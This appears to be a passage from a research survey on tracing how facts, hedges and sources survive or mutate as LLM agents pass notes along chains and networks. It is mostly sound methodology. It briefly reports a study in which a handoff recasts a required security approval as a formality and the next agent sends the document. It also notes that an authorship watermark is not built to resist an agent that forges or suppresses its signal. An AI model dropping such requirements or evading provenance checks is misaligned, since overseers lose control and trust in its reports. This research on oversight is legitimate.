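Philologists, who study how texts are transmitted, have worked on the same problem since the nineteenth century. Camps, Randon-Furling and Godreau (2025), in *On the Transmission of Texts*, describe the classic approach, the method of common errors. If two copies share a mistake that was not in the original, they probably descend from a copy that contained it, whereas two copies that share an original reading may each have taken it directly from the original. The resulting family tree is called a *stemma*.

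The same reasoning applies to agents. If two late notes both contain the error "four spikes", that suggests a common ancestor with the same error. Sharing the correct "three spikes" is little evidence of which branch they belong to. The inference is weaker for agents than for scribes because agents running the same model may make the same change independently. As with a planted marker, the researcher needs to know how often the change appears without being copied.

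In *Information Evolution in Social Networks*, Adamic, Lento and colleagues (2014) followed 4,087 memes, texts that people copied, pasted and sometimes edited, through more than 460 million Facebook posts. To identify each post's parent, they compared it with earlier posts of the same meme by the user's friends and picked the one with the smallest edit distance, using time to break ties. One meme asked people to add their place of birth, and many users produced identical versions without copying each other because they came from the same city.

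Their rule is known to tend to underestimate how much people changed the wording, because it always picks the closest text. If D had really taken F3 from C, an arrow from B would make the rewording look smaller than it was. Their result was a forest of separate trees, since some posts had no visible parent. For example, users had deleted the source or had seen the meme on a page that no friend ran.

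Tree methods fail when a text has more than one parent, which philologists call *contamination*. *Can the Language of the Collation be Translated* (2022) describes manuscripts whose scribes copied two parts from different source manuscripts, so the parts belong in different places on the tree. A tree of the cold-store notes must put D under either B or C. Putting it under B leaves the qualifier F4 without an ancestor, and putting it under C leaves the recommendation F5 without one.

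*Predicate Logic as a Modeling Language* (2013) defines a stemma as a connected graph with a single root and no loops, in which a manuscript may have several parents. It also points out that most methods from biology place every surviving copy at the tip of a branch, although one surviving manuscript may be the ancestor of another. Nearly every ancestor survives in an agent log, so a lineage graph for reasoning must let surviving fragments be ancestors of others, and let a fragment have several parents. Unlike a stemma, it also needs several roots, because the sensor log and the maintenance schedule can each introduce fragments.

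Researchers who run the agents themselves can save everything, which gives them a great advantage over philologists. Camps and colleagues estimate that up to 99% of the manuscripts of medieval French tales of chivalry are lost, so scholars have to infer most of the links between manuscripts.

### What the log has to contain

Ruling out impossible ancestors works only if the researcher knows what each agent saw. For every call to a model, the log should contain:

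- the complete prompt as the model received it, including the handoff and any earlier history
- each tool result, both as the tool returned it and as the model received it
- the complete output, and the part of it that the software passed on
- the files and stored notes that the agent opened, with their versions
- the model, its settings, the time, and identifiers for the calls whose output it read

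Keeping two versions of each tool result is useful because they can differ badly, as Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026) found in *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window*. Their agent looked for the causes of computer faults in recordings of a Linux system's activity. Its *harness*, the software that runs the tools and assembles the prompt, cut long tool results at a fixed number of characters. Over 720 runs it cut 3,827 of 11,189 results, about a third, even though the largest prompt filled only 5.75% of the context window.

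The cut deleted whatever came late in the text. Across 742 calls with shortened results, one list reached the model in 99.3% of calls and another in only 4.7%. Processes that started during the recording appeared in the first list, while those already running appeared only in the second. Across two test applications, the agent solved 40 to 55 of 60 faults involving newly started processes, but only 0 to 24 of 60 involving processes already running.

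Sehgal and colleagues describe an agent's context as a pipeline that can lose information at each stage. A tool *produces* a result, the harness *delivers* some of it, the agent acts on it, the harness *retains* part of the history, and the agent *transfers* its findings to whatever comes next. In a separate set of 554 worker agents, 51% stopped at exactly their step limit, and 98 handed over nothing. At the next stage, a missing report looks the same as a report that nothing was wrong.

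The field data can't show that the cut caused the wrong diagnoses, partly because the repaired harness also came with two new analysis tools. The researchers therefore ran a controlled experiment of 145 runs, keeping the agent, model, tools and task the same and restoring the defects one at a time. The table gives medians for faults caused by a process that started during the recording. Yield is the number of findings the agent recorded divided by the number of computations it ran.

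| Condition | Correct | Tool calls | Computations | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired | 14 of 15 | 53 | 18 | 0.61 |
| Results cut | 15 of 15 | 68 | 32 | 0.34 |
| Results cut, fields in reverse order | 15 of 15 | 76 | 36 | 0.31 |
| Reverse order, nothing cut | 10 of 10 | 48 | 16 | 0.61 |

Sehgal and colleagues had predicted that reversing the fields would lower accuracy, because the cut would then delete the process at fault from every listing. The cut did delete it, but the agent still named the process every time. The agent did extra work to build other tables, and the process appeared at the top of them because it was the busiest in the recording.

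They also replayed a larger recording from a production system, where the process at fault didn't stand out. The agent was right in 3 of 6 runs with complete results and in 0 of 5 with cut results. This fits the idea that cutting results lowers accuracy when the agent has no other way to find the answer, but eleven runs of one recording are too few to settle it.

The reversed condition is the most instructive for a tracer. The listing the tools produced contained the name in the answer, but the listing that reached the model didn't. A graph built from the tools' output would therefore have included a mistaken arrow from the listing to the answer.

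The stages also show where a fragment was lost. Suppose F4 is in the first agent's note in all 40 chains. The harness delivers it to the second agent in 36 of them. In 30, it is still in the prompt when that agent writes its own note, and in 12, it is in the new note. Overall survival is 30%, the product of 90%, 83% and 40%. An agent that never received F4 can't have chosen to omit it, so the agent's own selection rate is 12 out of 30.

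### Recording provenance as the agents work

A system can record descent as it runs, as Cao and Dou did with their provenance records, instead of reconstructing it afterwards. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) describes a shared graph of individual claims, each stored with its source and a timestamp. When a message arrives, software splits it into claims and classifies each one as a restatement of a confirmed claim, a conflict with one, or a new claim. The graph's arrows show which claims support or contradict each other. Tracing descent requires a second kind of arrow, because a claim can support another without being its ancestor.

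Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, reviewed 71 works on recording what agents do and why. They define nine relations that such a record can contain, and they separate relations of evidence from relations of influence. A false memory can cause an action while supporting nothing. They also label each relation by how it came to be in the record, and the labels suit a lineage graph well:

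- *Instrumented*: the software logged it. B's note was in D's prompt.
- *Inferred*: a person or model judged it afterwards. D's version of F3 came from B's.
- *Declared*: the agent said so. D writes "according to B".

Declared links are the weakest, because an agent can cite a note it didn't use. Inferred links vary in strength, and most links between fragments are inferred. A single accuracy score for the whole graph would mix inferred links with undisputed logged facts, so Wang, Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting the two separately.

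The review found three gaps. Few systems combine detailed provenance with more than one use, such as checking claims and repairing errors. None of the benchmarks in its 25-entry catalogue tests the whole path from evidence through tools, memory and intermediate claims to the final answer. The reviewed works also contain little about protecting records from later alteration. The review started from 15 chosen works and followed citations, with no independent second coder, so it may have missed systems that fill one of these gaps.

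The second gap matters most here because it means tracers have no ready-made set of correct lineages to test their software on. Building one is hard even in principle, because two careful annotators may disagree about whether D took F3 from B, from C or from both. One of the review's remedies is to score each arrow separately, giving more weight to those that more annotators drew. Researchers can also plant markers to get arrows whose origin they know.

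### A signal in the words themselves

Sometimes there is no log, only a final text that several agents wrote together. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this case, Implicit Execution Tracing, which gives each agent a secret key that slightly biases its choice of words.

Before the agent picks a token, the software shuffles the vocabulary into an order that depends on the key and the preceding text. It then slightly raises the scores of the tokens in some positions and lowers others, following a pattern that also depends on the key. A reader notices nothing. An auditor who holds all the keys can repeat the shuffling for each token y_j in the finished text and look up its value in each agent's pattern, x_j(a). The auditor then averages these values over a window of w tokens:

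f(t, a) = (1/w) · Σ x_j(a), for j from t to t + w − 1

The average is positive for the agent that wrote the passage, because the software had favoured tokens with high values, and close to zero for the other agents. The auditor slides the window along the text, marks a boundary where the pattern of scores shifts, and assigns each segment to the agent with the highest score.

Nian and colleagues tested this with groups of four to six agents, all running Llama-3.1-8B, arranged in a chain, a star or a tree. The method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent, compared with 74% to 84% for two existing watermarks that used a separate key for each agent, and at most 32% for GPT-5 mini, which had only the text. The new method had a clearer lead in recovering which agent's text followed which. Its similarity to the true pattern was 0.91 to 0.95, against 0.33 to 0.62 for the watermarks.

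Despite its name, the method identifies only who wrote the words, not where the reasoning came from. When D rewrites B's version of F3, D picks every token, so the sentence carries D's signal and none of B's. If each agent in a chain rewrites the whole note, the method can identify only the last writer from the final text. It suits systems that paste contributions together, but even there it recovers the order of the segments in the text, which may not match who read whom.

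The cold-store note is also short for this method, which worked best with a window of 64 tokens, while the whole note has roughly 60. Rewriting by software outside the system weakens the signal. In a test where the auditor already knew the true boundaries, translating the text into Chinese and back lowered token accuracy by 5.3%, and replacing a tenth of the segments with unmarked text lowered it by 5.6%. All the agents have to cooperate, because Nian and colleagues did not design the method to withstand an agent that suppresses or forges a signal.

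### Survival curves

With the graph in place, a researcher can measure how long fragments last. Let S(k) be the share of chains in which a fragment is present after k hops. Plotted against k, this is the *survival curve*. If lost fragments never return, the *loss per hop* is the share of remaining carriers that disappear at hop k:

loss(k) = 1 − S(k) / S(k−1)

When every hop keeps the fragment with the same probability r, the curve is S(k) = r^k. The *half-life* is the number of hops after which half the chains have lost it:

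half-life = ln(0.5) / ln(r)

With r = 0.9, 43% of chains still have the fragment after eight hops, and the half-life is 6.6 hops.

A fragment that vanishes at hop 2 and returns at hop 3 counts as present at hop 3, so S(k) can rise. It helps to plot a second curve showing the share of chains in which the fragment has been present at every hop so far, but that curve is very sensitive to matching errors. If a matcher recognises the fragment 90% of the time and its misses are independent, a fragment that never disappears will be matched at all four of four hops in only 66% of chains. A person should check the apparent gaps before interpreting them.

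Measured survival curves often flatten. In Cao and Dou's one-model chains without provenance records, the share of outputs equivalent to the original claim was 74.7%, 68.9%, 65.8%, 64.0% and 62.7% after stages one to five. The net loss per stage fell from 25% to about 2%. Extrapolating from the first stage at a constant rate of loss would have predicted 23% after five stages.

It is tempting to conclude that claims become more stable as agents pass them on. They may do, for instance because a model readily repeats its own phrasing. But a plateau can also come from mixing durable and fragile fragments. Suppose half the fragments always survive, and each of the others survives a hop with probability 0.5:

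S(k) = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5^k

The total survival rate is 75% after one hop, 62.5% after two and 56% after three. It approaches 50% but never reaches it, so a half-life is useless here. The decline slows because the fragile fragments disappear, not because any fragment becomes more durable.

A second batch of chains from the same original notes can distinguish between the two explanations. The researcher takes the fragments that survived four hops in the first batch and measures how many survive the first hop of the second. In the mixed example, 94% of those fragments are of the durable kind, so about 97% should survive. If all fragments were equally fragile and rewording had stabilised the survivors, only 75% would survive, as before. Cao and Dou ran every claim three times, so their design would allow this check. They also averaged over five models, and mixing models with low and high loss rates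 flattens a curve in the same way.

Survival curves treat a fragment as either present or absent. To include mutation, a researcher can use a *transition matrix*, which gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state in one hop. The numbers here are invented:

| State before the hop | Intact after | Mutated after | Absent after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
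| Mutated | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| Absent | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.95 |

To find the chance that a fragment is intact after two hops, the researcher adds the probabilities of every route to that state. A fragment that starts intact can stay intact twice (0.80 × 0.80), mutate and then be corrected (0.10 × 0.05), or vanish and then return (0.10 × 0.02), which gives a total of 0.647. The chance that it is mutated after two hops is 0.163, so 81% of chains still have some version of it.

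Multiplying like this assumes that the next state depends only on the present one, as in the Markov model that researchers have fitted to planted errors. Mixing durable and fragile fragments breaks this assumption, which comparing predicted and observed two-hop figures will often reveal. The matrix also requires following each fragment individually. Cao and Dou's percentages for each stage are not enough, because a steady 11% of contradicted claims could be the same claims throughout or different ones each time.

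### Growth in branching networks

In a network, several agents may read the same note, so a fragment can spread even if most readers drop it. The *growth factor* is the average number of new carriers that each carrier produces:

growth = readers per carrier × probability that a reader restates the fragment

If each note has three readers and each reader restates F3 with probability 0.4, the average number of carriers grows by a factor of 1.2 per generation, so one carrier leads to an average of 1.7 carriers in the third generation (1.2³). With two readers, the factor is 0.8 and the average falls to 0.5. In a straight chain of the same agents, F3 would reach the third hop only 6% of the time. Each reader is equally likely to restate F3 in all three cases, so a survival rate from a chain can't predict spread in a network unless the researcher also knows how many agents read each note.

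Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, measured how a false claim spread among six copies of grok-4.3. They gave the claim to one agent in each of 36 fictional yes-or-no tasks and varied how many neighbours each agent had. On average, a third of the neighbours who received the claim adopted it, whatever the number of neighbours, so the number of new carriers in the first generation rose from 0.67 with two neighbours to 1.33 with four and 1.67 with five.

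A growth factor above 1 means that a fragment tends to spread at first, but not that it will take over. With six agents, there are soon none left who don't already have the claim. On 12 of the tasks, the researchers let the claim spread until it stopped. On average, 20% of the other agents adopted it with two neighbours, and 33% with four or five.

Chance also affects whether a claim spreads. In simulations of 32 agents, Niu and colleagues counted an outbreak when at least seven agents had passed the claim on as true. Outbreaks occurred in only about 20% of runs with a growth factor of 1.2, and still occurred in about 5% with a factor of 0.64. Camps and colleagues model manuscripts similarly, as copies that each have some chance of producing another copy and some chance of being lost. Whole lines can die out early by chance, so the disappearance of F4 from one network is weak evidence about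 F4.

The calculation also assumes that adding readers doesn't change how each one treats the message. If a sender has a fixed amount of communication to divide among its readers, each link gets weaker as the number of readers grows. Niu and colleagues prove that, in the simplest version of their model, the growth factor then doesn't depend on the number of readers. For agents, the researcher should measure the restatement probability again whenever the number of readers changes.

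### Counting chains instead of fragments

Forty chains with five fragments each give 200 observations, but they are not independent. An agent that writes a very short note may drop three fragments at once. Later hops also depend on earlier ones, since a fragment that disappears at hop 2 will usually be missing at hops 3 and 4.

Suppose 60% of the 200 fragments survive. Treating them as independent gives a 95% margin of about 7 percentage points. In the most extreme case, each chain keeps either all its fragments or none, so there are really only 40 observations and the margin is 15 points. Most data lie in between. For m fragments per chain with an average correlation ρ, the effective number of observations is

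total observations / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With m = 5 and ρ = 0.5, the 200 observations are worth about 67, and the margin is 12 points.

The researcher can account for correlation within chains by resampling whole chains. With 40 chains, the program draws 40 at random, allowing repeats, keeps every fragment and hop of each chain it draws, and recalculates the survival curve. After a few thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the results at each hop gives the 95% confidence interval. In a branching network, all the branches share a starting point and often share agents, so the researcher resamples whole networks instead.

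Conclusions about notes in general still need the note as the unit of analysis, and the choice of unit can matter a lot. In the experiment by Sehgal and colleagues, the agent was right in all 15 runs with cut results, but these were three runs on each of five recordings. If all 15 runs were independent, they would rule out a failure rate above about 18%. If repeats of the same recording always give the same result, there are only five independent results, and the failure rate on new recordings could be as high as 45%.

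## Which parts of the reasoning disappear

In February 2026, Ghafouri and Ferrara drew survival curves for a short news article, then repeated the experiment with opinions and arguments. All agents used Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash at its default temperature of 1. Each condition had 100 independent chains of 100 agents. Each agent received only the previous agent's text and the same request: "Share the important parts of this information with the next AI agent." There was no length limit.

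### A news article after a hundred hops

The article in Study 1 reports that a city will spend $4.7 million renovating three libraries. It also gives the council vote, survey results and the objections of a councilman who voted no. Of the 26 elements on the researchers' list, an average of 8.8 (34%) remained after 100 hops. Nearly all the loss happened in the first 20 hops. When a final agent rewrote the text for a human reader, the average changed by only 0.1 elements.

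| Elements | Present after 100 hops | Half-life in hops |
|---|---|---|
| Town, council, sum of money, quantities | 50% or more | over 100 |
| People's names, dates, council vote | 25% to 50% | 7 to 57 |
| Percentages, quotations, duration, claims, hedges | under 25% | 1 to 3 |

The town's name survived in every chain. Hedges and claims had a half-life of one hop, meaning about half of them disappeared after a single handoff.

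The 100 chains give only limited support for this ranking because they all started from the same article. Five of the twelve categories contained a single element. The finding that place names survive, for example, is based only on the name Riverside. Elements in the same category could also fare very differently. About 200 people read either the original or a version that had gone through the chain. Percentages were among the first categories to disappear, but 88% of those who read the later version correctly recalled the share of residents who supported the renovation. Only 2% recalled the number of new jobs, although quantities were among the most durable categories.

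Ghafouri and Ferrara conclude that hedges disappear while the assertions they qualified often remain, so tentative claims arrive as firm ones. The article they sent through the chains is weak evidence for this. One of its two hedges, "likely to increase", belongs to the councilman's warning about the budget, and after transmission only 1% of readers could identify him. The claims on the list, including his other objection that the timeline was unrealistic, disappeared as fast as the hedges. The chains may therefore have dropped the whole warning rather than passing it on as a certainty. A tracer has to record whether a hedge disappeared alone or with its claim.

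The chains shortened the text from 195 words to about 50, and two thirds of the elements disappeared, leaving 8.8 of 26. They mostly deleted material without replacing it with generic text, so the surviving elements were packed slightly more densely than before. Embedding similarity to the original fell only to about 0.78 because the text was still about library renovations in Riverside.

### Competing viewpoints and weaker arguments

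Study 3 used a text with three views on how organisations should handle personal data. One stressed the benefits of wider access, another the risks of collecting more, and the third the trust between institutions and the people whose data they hold. The text attributed each view to people who hold it, with phrases such as "some observers suggest". After 100 hops, an average of 0.91 of the three views remained, and most of the loss again occurred in the first 20 hops. The original said that every approach involves trade-offs, and 59% of the final texts still did.

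The chains also changed how the text presented the disagreement. Words of balance and contrast, such as "however" and "trade-off", fell by 63% as a share of the text. Words such as "pillars" and "key principles" rose by 74%, and numbered lists appeared where the original had none. If two agents disagree about a diagnosis, a later reader might similarly receive a list of factors to consider, with no sign of the disagreement.

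The count of surviving views may exaggerate the loss, because a view counted as present only if at least two of its keywords appeared, and a brief paraphrase could contain fewer. But a language model also rated whole texts on a scale from 1 (viewpoints that people hold) to 5 (an analytical framework), and those ratings also rose substantially, from 1.33 to 3.29.

In Study 4, Ghafouri and Ferrara tested whether weaker arguments disappear before stronger ones. They wrote one text about allowing apartment buildings in areas of single-family homes and another about inviting a controversial speaker to a university. Each text gave one strong and one weak argument for each side. They used "strong" as the political scientists Chong and Druckman had, to describe considerations that come readily to people's minds and seem relevant to them, so a weak argument can still be valid. For each argument, Ghafouri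 and Ferrara looked for eight key words or phrases.

After 100 hops, the strong arguments kept 25% of their phrases and the weak ones kept 14%, or about two phrases compared with one. Arguments for and against the proposals kept similar shares, at 19% and 20%.

The researchers also sent each argument through its own chains. The advantage of the strong arguments then nearly disappeared. They did 4 points better for housing, but slightly worse than the weak arguments for the university speaker. The argument about the university's reputation kept 38% of its phrases when sent alone and 15% when it shared a text with the other three. The free-speech argument kept 18% alone and 27% with the others.

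Ghafouri and Ferrara take this as evidence that competition filters out weak arguments. With competition, the weak arguments lost 15 points on average and the strong ones lost 3, but there were only eight arguments and the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.13). Both texts also put the strong arguments first and third and the weak ones second and fourth, so a model that neglects the end of a text would produce some of the same pattern. Still, the individual changes are large enough to show that an argument's survival depends on what else is in the text.

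### Changing the request

An agent told to share "the important parts" may drop a hedge simply because it is following the request. Ghafouri and Ferrara tested only this request, and they acknowledge that a different request might produce different patterns.

*Facts Without Rules*, from August 2026, offers a partial test, because Wang and colleagues varied the request. They wrote 36 short scenarios about scheduling, personnel matters and similar office work. Each contains facts that the next agent needs for its task, along with statements that limit how it may use or interpret some piece of information. There are 72 of these boundary statements:

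- 24 audience limits, which say who may receive a fact
- 24 disclosure caveats, which forbid mentioning something
- 14 hedges, such as "Probably caused by a home-network issue; not confirmed"
- 10 ownership statements, such as "Alex told me this privately"

The agents wrote handoffs under five conditions: an open summary, a shorter summary, a summary with an explicit request to keep the boundary statements, a template with separate sections, and a schema with named fields. Two more conditions set hard limits of 40 and 25 words. A judge scored each item 1 if it was preserved, 0.75 if paraphrased, 0.35 if weakened and 0 if absent. The table gives average scores for three models.

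| Condition | Boundaries, GPT-5-mini | Boundaries, DeepSeek-R1-32B | Boundaries, Qwen3-32B | Needed facts, lowest of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open summary | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Request to keep boundaries | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 40 words | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| 25 words | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.97 |

The paper's abstract gives scores for boundary statements of about 0.80 in free text and 0.57 under the 25-word limit. Those figures are close to DeepSeek's, while GPT-5-mini scored considerably higher in both conditions.

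The open summaries were longer than their sources, about 1.6 times as long for DeepSeek and three times as long for GPT-5-mini, so lack of room can't explain what they left out. DeepSeek dropped 11% of the boundary statements entirely but none of the needed facts. It dropped no boundary statements when asked to keep them, so the request accounts for much of the loss in its open summaries.

Asking for boundary statements to be kept was less effective when Wang and colleagues repeated the measurement on 493 scenarios that other researchers had written for a privacy test. The statements scored 0.47 in open summaries and 0.67 with the request, while facts scored 0.99 in both. Under the hard word limits, changing the label on the boundary statements from "context" to "instructions" moved the scores by no more than about 0.07 in either direction. A more forceful request to prioritize them raised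 Qwen's score by about 0.13 but did not reliably help DeepSeek.

People lose hedges too. *From 'May' to 'Is' (2026)*, a study of how models change a text's certainty when they are supposed to preserve its meaning, cites earlier findings that press releases, news reports and social media do not faithfully preserve the hedging in scientific claims.

The request in the 100-agent chains therefore probably increased the loss, though nobody has measured by how much. It does not explain the order in which parts of the reasoning disappear, because the word "important" doesn't imply that the name of a town matters more than a doubt about the budget.

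### Facts outlast hedges and sources

The 25-word limit affected some kinds of boundary statement much more than others. "Ordinary" in this table means the average over the five conditions without a hard word limit.

| Kind of statement | GPT-5-mini, ordinary | GPT-5-mini, 25 words | DeepSeek, ordinary | DeepSeek, 25 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audience limit | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Disclosure caveat | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.68 |
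| Hedge | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.38 |
| Ownership statement | 0.93 | 0.29 | 0.86 | 0.08 |

Under the tight limit, hedges and ownership statements scored far below the other categories in both models. There were too few of them to be sure which of the two scored lower. DeepSeek's ownership score is based on one paraphrase and nine omissions. With more room, the differences between categories were small, and the lowest was ownership for GPT-5-mini and hedges for DeepSeek.

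Across the three models, the 25-word handoffs omitted between 25% and 39% of all boundary statements but none of the needed facts. Wang and colleagues also emphasise that a handoff's score for facts barely correlated with its score for boundaries (r = −0.04 for GPT-5-mini and 0.09 for DeepSeek). This is weaker evidence than it looks, because almost every handoff scored near the maximum for facts, which left little variation that could correlate with the boundary scores.

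Only part of this applies to reasoning, because the study is about privacy. "Do not mention the appointment" limits what an agent may do with a fact without changing the fact, whereas removing "not confirmed" from a diagnosis changes the claim. The rows that matter for an argument are hedges, which are qualifiers, and ownership statements, which are a kind of attribution. The finding that facts survived is also limited, since the researchers chose facts that the next task required. An agent can often carry out a recommendation without knowing its premises, which are needed only when somebody wants to check it. Neither study measured how well premises survive compared with the conclusions they support.

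Wang and colleagues ran a three-hop control on 12 of the scenarios. When each agent could see the whole previous handoff, boundary scores declined only a little after the first hop, and the confidence intervals for the declines included zero. When agents recalled only part of the handoff from memory, scores fell by 0.38 for GPT-5-mini and 0.28 for DeepSeek, and both intervals excluded zero. The small decline with full handoffs resembles the levelling-off in the 100-agent chains. Repeated compression did much more damage in the chains where Liu's agents were still discovering the rules of their world.

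The same control shows why a tracer should check the handoffs as well as the final answer. Leaks of private information sometimes decreased at later hops because the agents had lost both the private fact and the statement protecting it.

### Losing the doubt and keeping the claim

The news article did not settle whether hedges disappear together with their claims or on their own. *Explicit, Not Longer* (Kwon, 2026) measured the two outcomes separately. Kwon wrote 60 claims in two forms with the same content. One form gave the claim's source or certainty in a bracketed aside, such as "(unconfirmed)", and the other gave it in labelled fields, such as "CERTAINTY: rumor". A model then compressed each claim together with filler notes, and a separate reader judged what was left without knowing which form the model had been given.

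Claude Haiku 4.5 had to fit eight notes into 25 words:

| Outcome | Bracketed aside | Labelled fields |
|---|---|---|
| Claim kept with its doubt or source | 21% | 44% |
| Claim kept as plain fact | 28% | 11% |
| Claim dropped | 52% | 45% |

About half the bracketed claims disappeared, and 28 of the 49 that survived were restated as plain facts. With labelled fields, this happened to 11 of 55. Across this limit and an even tighter one of 12 words, the doubt or source survived about 15 percentage points more often with labelled fields, both on Haiku and on the larger Claude Sonnet 4.5. Padding the aside with extra words did not help.

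In these runs, the models judged their own compressed notes, which could hide shared mistakes. Kwon also checked the results with a scoring program that used no model and with 50 hand-labelled cases, and both favoured the labelled fields. The number of claims turned out to matter more than the self-judging. An earlier version of the experiment used only ten claims, all from office work, and found a difference of 3.7 points that could easily have been chance. Kwon concluded from it that the effect was absent in some models, but later withdrew that conclusion. Ghafouri and Ferrara used an even smaller sample, with only two hedges.

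A doubt can also stay in the text but lose its effect. In Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, a reviewing agent finds that a document needs security approval before anyone sends it out. In one example, the handoff describes the missing approval as a formality, and the next agent sends the document. Light summarising weakened or removed such requirements in 25% of cases, though no agent in that condition took a forbidden action. A simulated sequence of several compressions weakened or removed them in 97.2% of cases. This is not a rate of loss per hop, because Sun and colleagues had one model write the whole sequence in a single reply and changed the framing and format at the same time.

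Vague wording can fail in the same way. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a private fact with different warnings. It disclosed the fact in 44 of 48 cases with no warning, in 35 when told to "use discretion", and in 2 when told explicitly that the fact was confidential. If a successor turns "the third spike may be false" into "some readings are uncertain", the hedge remains but may no longer affect what anyone does.

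### Which findings hold across designs

The three studies that counted hedges differ in almost everything else.

| | Ghafouri and Ferrara, Study 1 | Wang and colleagues, main test | Kwon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting material | one article | 36 scenarios | 60 claims |
| Models writing the handoffs | one | three | two |
| Hops | 100 | one | one |
| Length limit | none | none, 40 or 25 words | 25 or 12 words for eight notes |
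| Request | share the important parts | five versions, plus hard limits | compress the notes |

Even so, they agree that qualifiers are easily lost. The first two also found that hedges disappear sooner than the facts a reader would use to identify the text's topic or carry out a task. This holds for models from Google, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba (Qwen), after one hop and after many, although the difference can be small when there is enough space.

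There is less evidence on attributions, but it suggests that they also tend to disappear. Ownership statements scored lowest under the 25-word limit, the article no longer mentioned the dissenting councilman, and the text on data lost the phrases that attributed views to people. However, people's names as a group were preserved better than hedges, so an agent may keep a name but lose the record of what that person claimed.

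The 34% retained in Study 1 comes from one article, one model and one request, and does not generalise. In an earlier study that Kwon summarises, 55% of memory entries drawn from conversational hearsay lost the claim's source or certainty, compared with 7% of those drawn from business email. The detailed ranking of dates, votes and percentages also comes from the Study 1 article alone. The finding that weaker arguments disappear is the one that most needs repeating, because it has been shown with only one model and two texts whose order never changed.

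### A prediction for the cold store

What follows is a prediction for the base chain of the cold-store design, with its 300-character limit.

F4 should disappear first because it is a qualifier, and an agent can move the defrosting to 04:00 without it. The loss may take two hops, because the original note fits within the limit and gives F4 its own sentence. The second agent might shorten that sentence to an aside such as "(one sensor is new)", which keeps the observation but omits what it implies about the third spike. A later agent would then have little reason to keep the aside. Under the 150-character limit, F4 should more often disappear at the first hop.

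F2 is the next most likely to disappear, though the evidence is much weaker because the studies did not compare premises with conclusions. F1 should last longer because it describes the problem, but agents may drop the number three. F3 and F5 should last longest because they state what is wrong and what the next agent should do. The fourth successor might then write, "Spikes near 02:00 are probably due to defrosting. Move it to 04:00 and compare."

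A reader of that note would wrongly conclude that every spike was real and that nobody had doubted the sensors. The mistake could become more serious after the test. Suppose defrosting does cause two of the spikes, and the replacement sensor produces a false one near 02:00 every night. When the defrosting schedule changes, two spikes move to 04:00 and the false one stays near 02:00. Someone who had read F4 would check the sensor, but someone who had read only the last note might reject the correct diagnosis because defrosting no longer explains the 02:00 spike.

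This prediction is wrong if F4 survives in about as many of the 40 base chains as F5. That result would mean that qualifiers survive better in a short, finished argument than these studies suggest. A further set of chains could test a label on F4, such as "DOUBT: third spike may be false (replacement sensor)", against the same words in brackets after F1. If the label makes no difference, the advantage that Kwon found may depend on much tighter limits than those on this note.

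## How surviving claims change and gain confidence

In the prediction for the cold store, F3 reaches the fourth successor almost intact, as "probably due to defrosting". Many surviving claims change more than this. An agent can keep a claim's subject and most of its words but change its meaning. Later agents then build on the new version, and a reader of the last note can't tell that anything changed.

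### Six kinds of mutation

The table shows what could happen to F3 ("Defrosting is therefore probably the cause") and F5 ("Move defrosting to 04:00 and compare").

| Mutation | Later sentence | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | Defrosting probably causes spikes in cold stores. | A claim about one warehouse now covers all of them. |
| Lost qualifier | Defrosting is the cause. | The sentence leaves no room for another cause. |
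| Added detail | Defrosting is probably the cause, because warm air from the coils reaches the sensors. | The agent supplied the mechanism itself. |
| Reversed cause | The spikes are probably triggering the defrosting. | Cause and effect have swapped places. |
| Merger | Defrosting probably ruined the old sensor. | F3 and F4 have fused into a claim that neither makes. |
| Conclusion cut off from its premise | Defrosting must run at 04:00. | A test has become a rule, and the reason for it is gone. |

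Combining several fragments into one sentence counts as a mutation only if the sentence makes a new claim. The second agent's "three spikes around 2 a.m. line up with the defrost cycle" combines F1 and F2 without adding a claim.

Comparing text sentence by sentence misses a conclusion that has kept its wording but lost its premises, so a tracer also has to compare the links between fragments. This comparison can also miss a reversal of cause and effect, because the words hardly change, so it is safer to ask a judge directly what causes what in each version.

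A claim can become overconfident even when its hedge stays the same. Suppose the evidence makes defrosting 70% likely to be the cause, and warm air from the coils would be the mechanism in half of those cases. A sentence that adds this mechanism is only 35% likely to be true, yet it still contains "probably". In Cao and Dou's five-model chains, such additions became more common from stage to stage. Losing a premise has a similar effect, because "probably" remains after the reason for it is gone.

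### The pull of prior expectations

Some mutations are accidents that differ from chain to chain, while others recur because the agents share an expectation. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) works out where a chain ends up if all its members reason by Bayes' rule. The paper is about languages, but its mathematics applies to any set of competing hypotheses.

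Each learner receives data from the previous one, adopts a hypothesis about what produced them, and uses that hypothesis to produce data for the next. Before seeing any data, a learner gives each hypothesis h a *prior* probability, P(h). After seeing data d, the learner gives it a *posterior* probability:

P(h | d) = P(d | h) · P(h) / P(d)

P(d | h) is the probability of the data if h is true, and P(d) is the average of that probability over all hypotheses, weighted by their priors. In the main version of the model, the learner then *samples* a hypothesis from the posterior, so it has a 30% chance of adopting one whose posterior probability is 0.3.

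Suppose that at some point the learners hold every hypothesis with exactly its prior probability. Data d then appear with probability P(d), and the next learner holds h with probability

Σ P(h | d) · P(d) = Σ P(d | h) · P(h) = P(h)

where the sums run over all possible data. The first step inserts Bayes' rule, and P(d) cancels. The second step works because the probabilities of all possible data under h add up to 1. A chain that has reached the prior therefore stays there. A standard theorem about Markov chains (sequences in which the next state depends only on the present one) does the rest. If every hypothesis can eventually lead to every other, and the chain doesn't cycle through them in a fixed rhythm, it approaches this distribution from any starting point.

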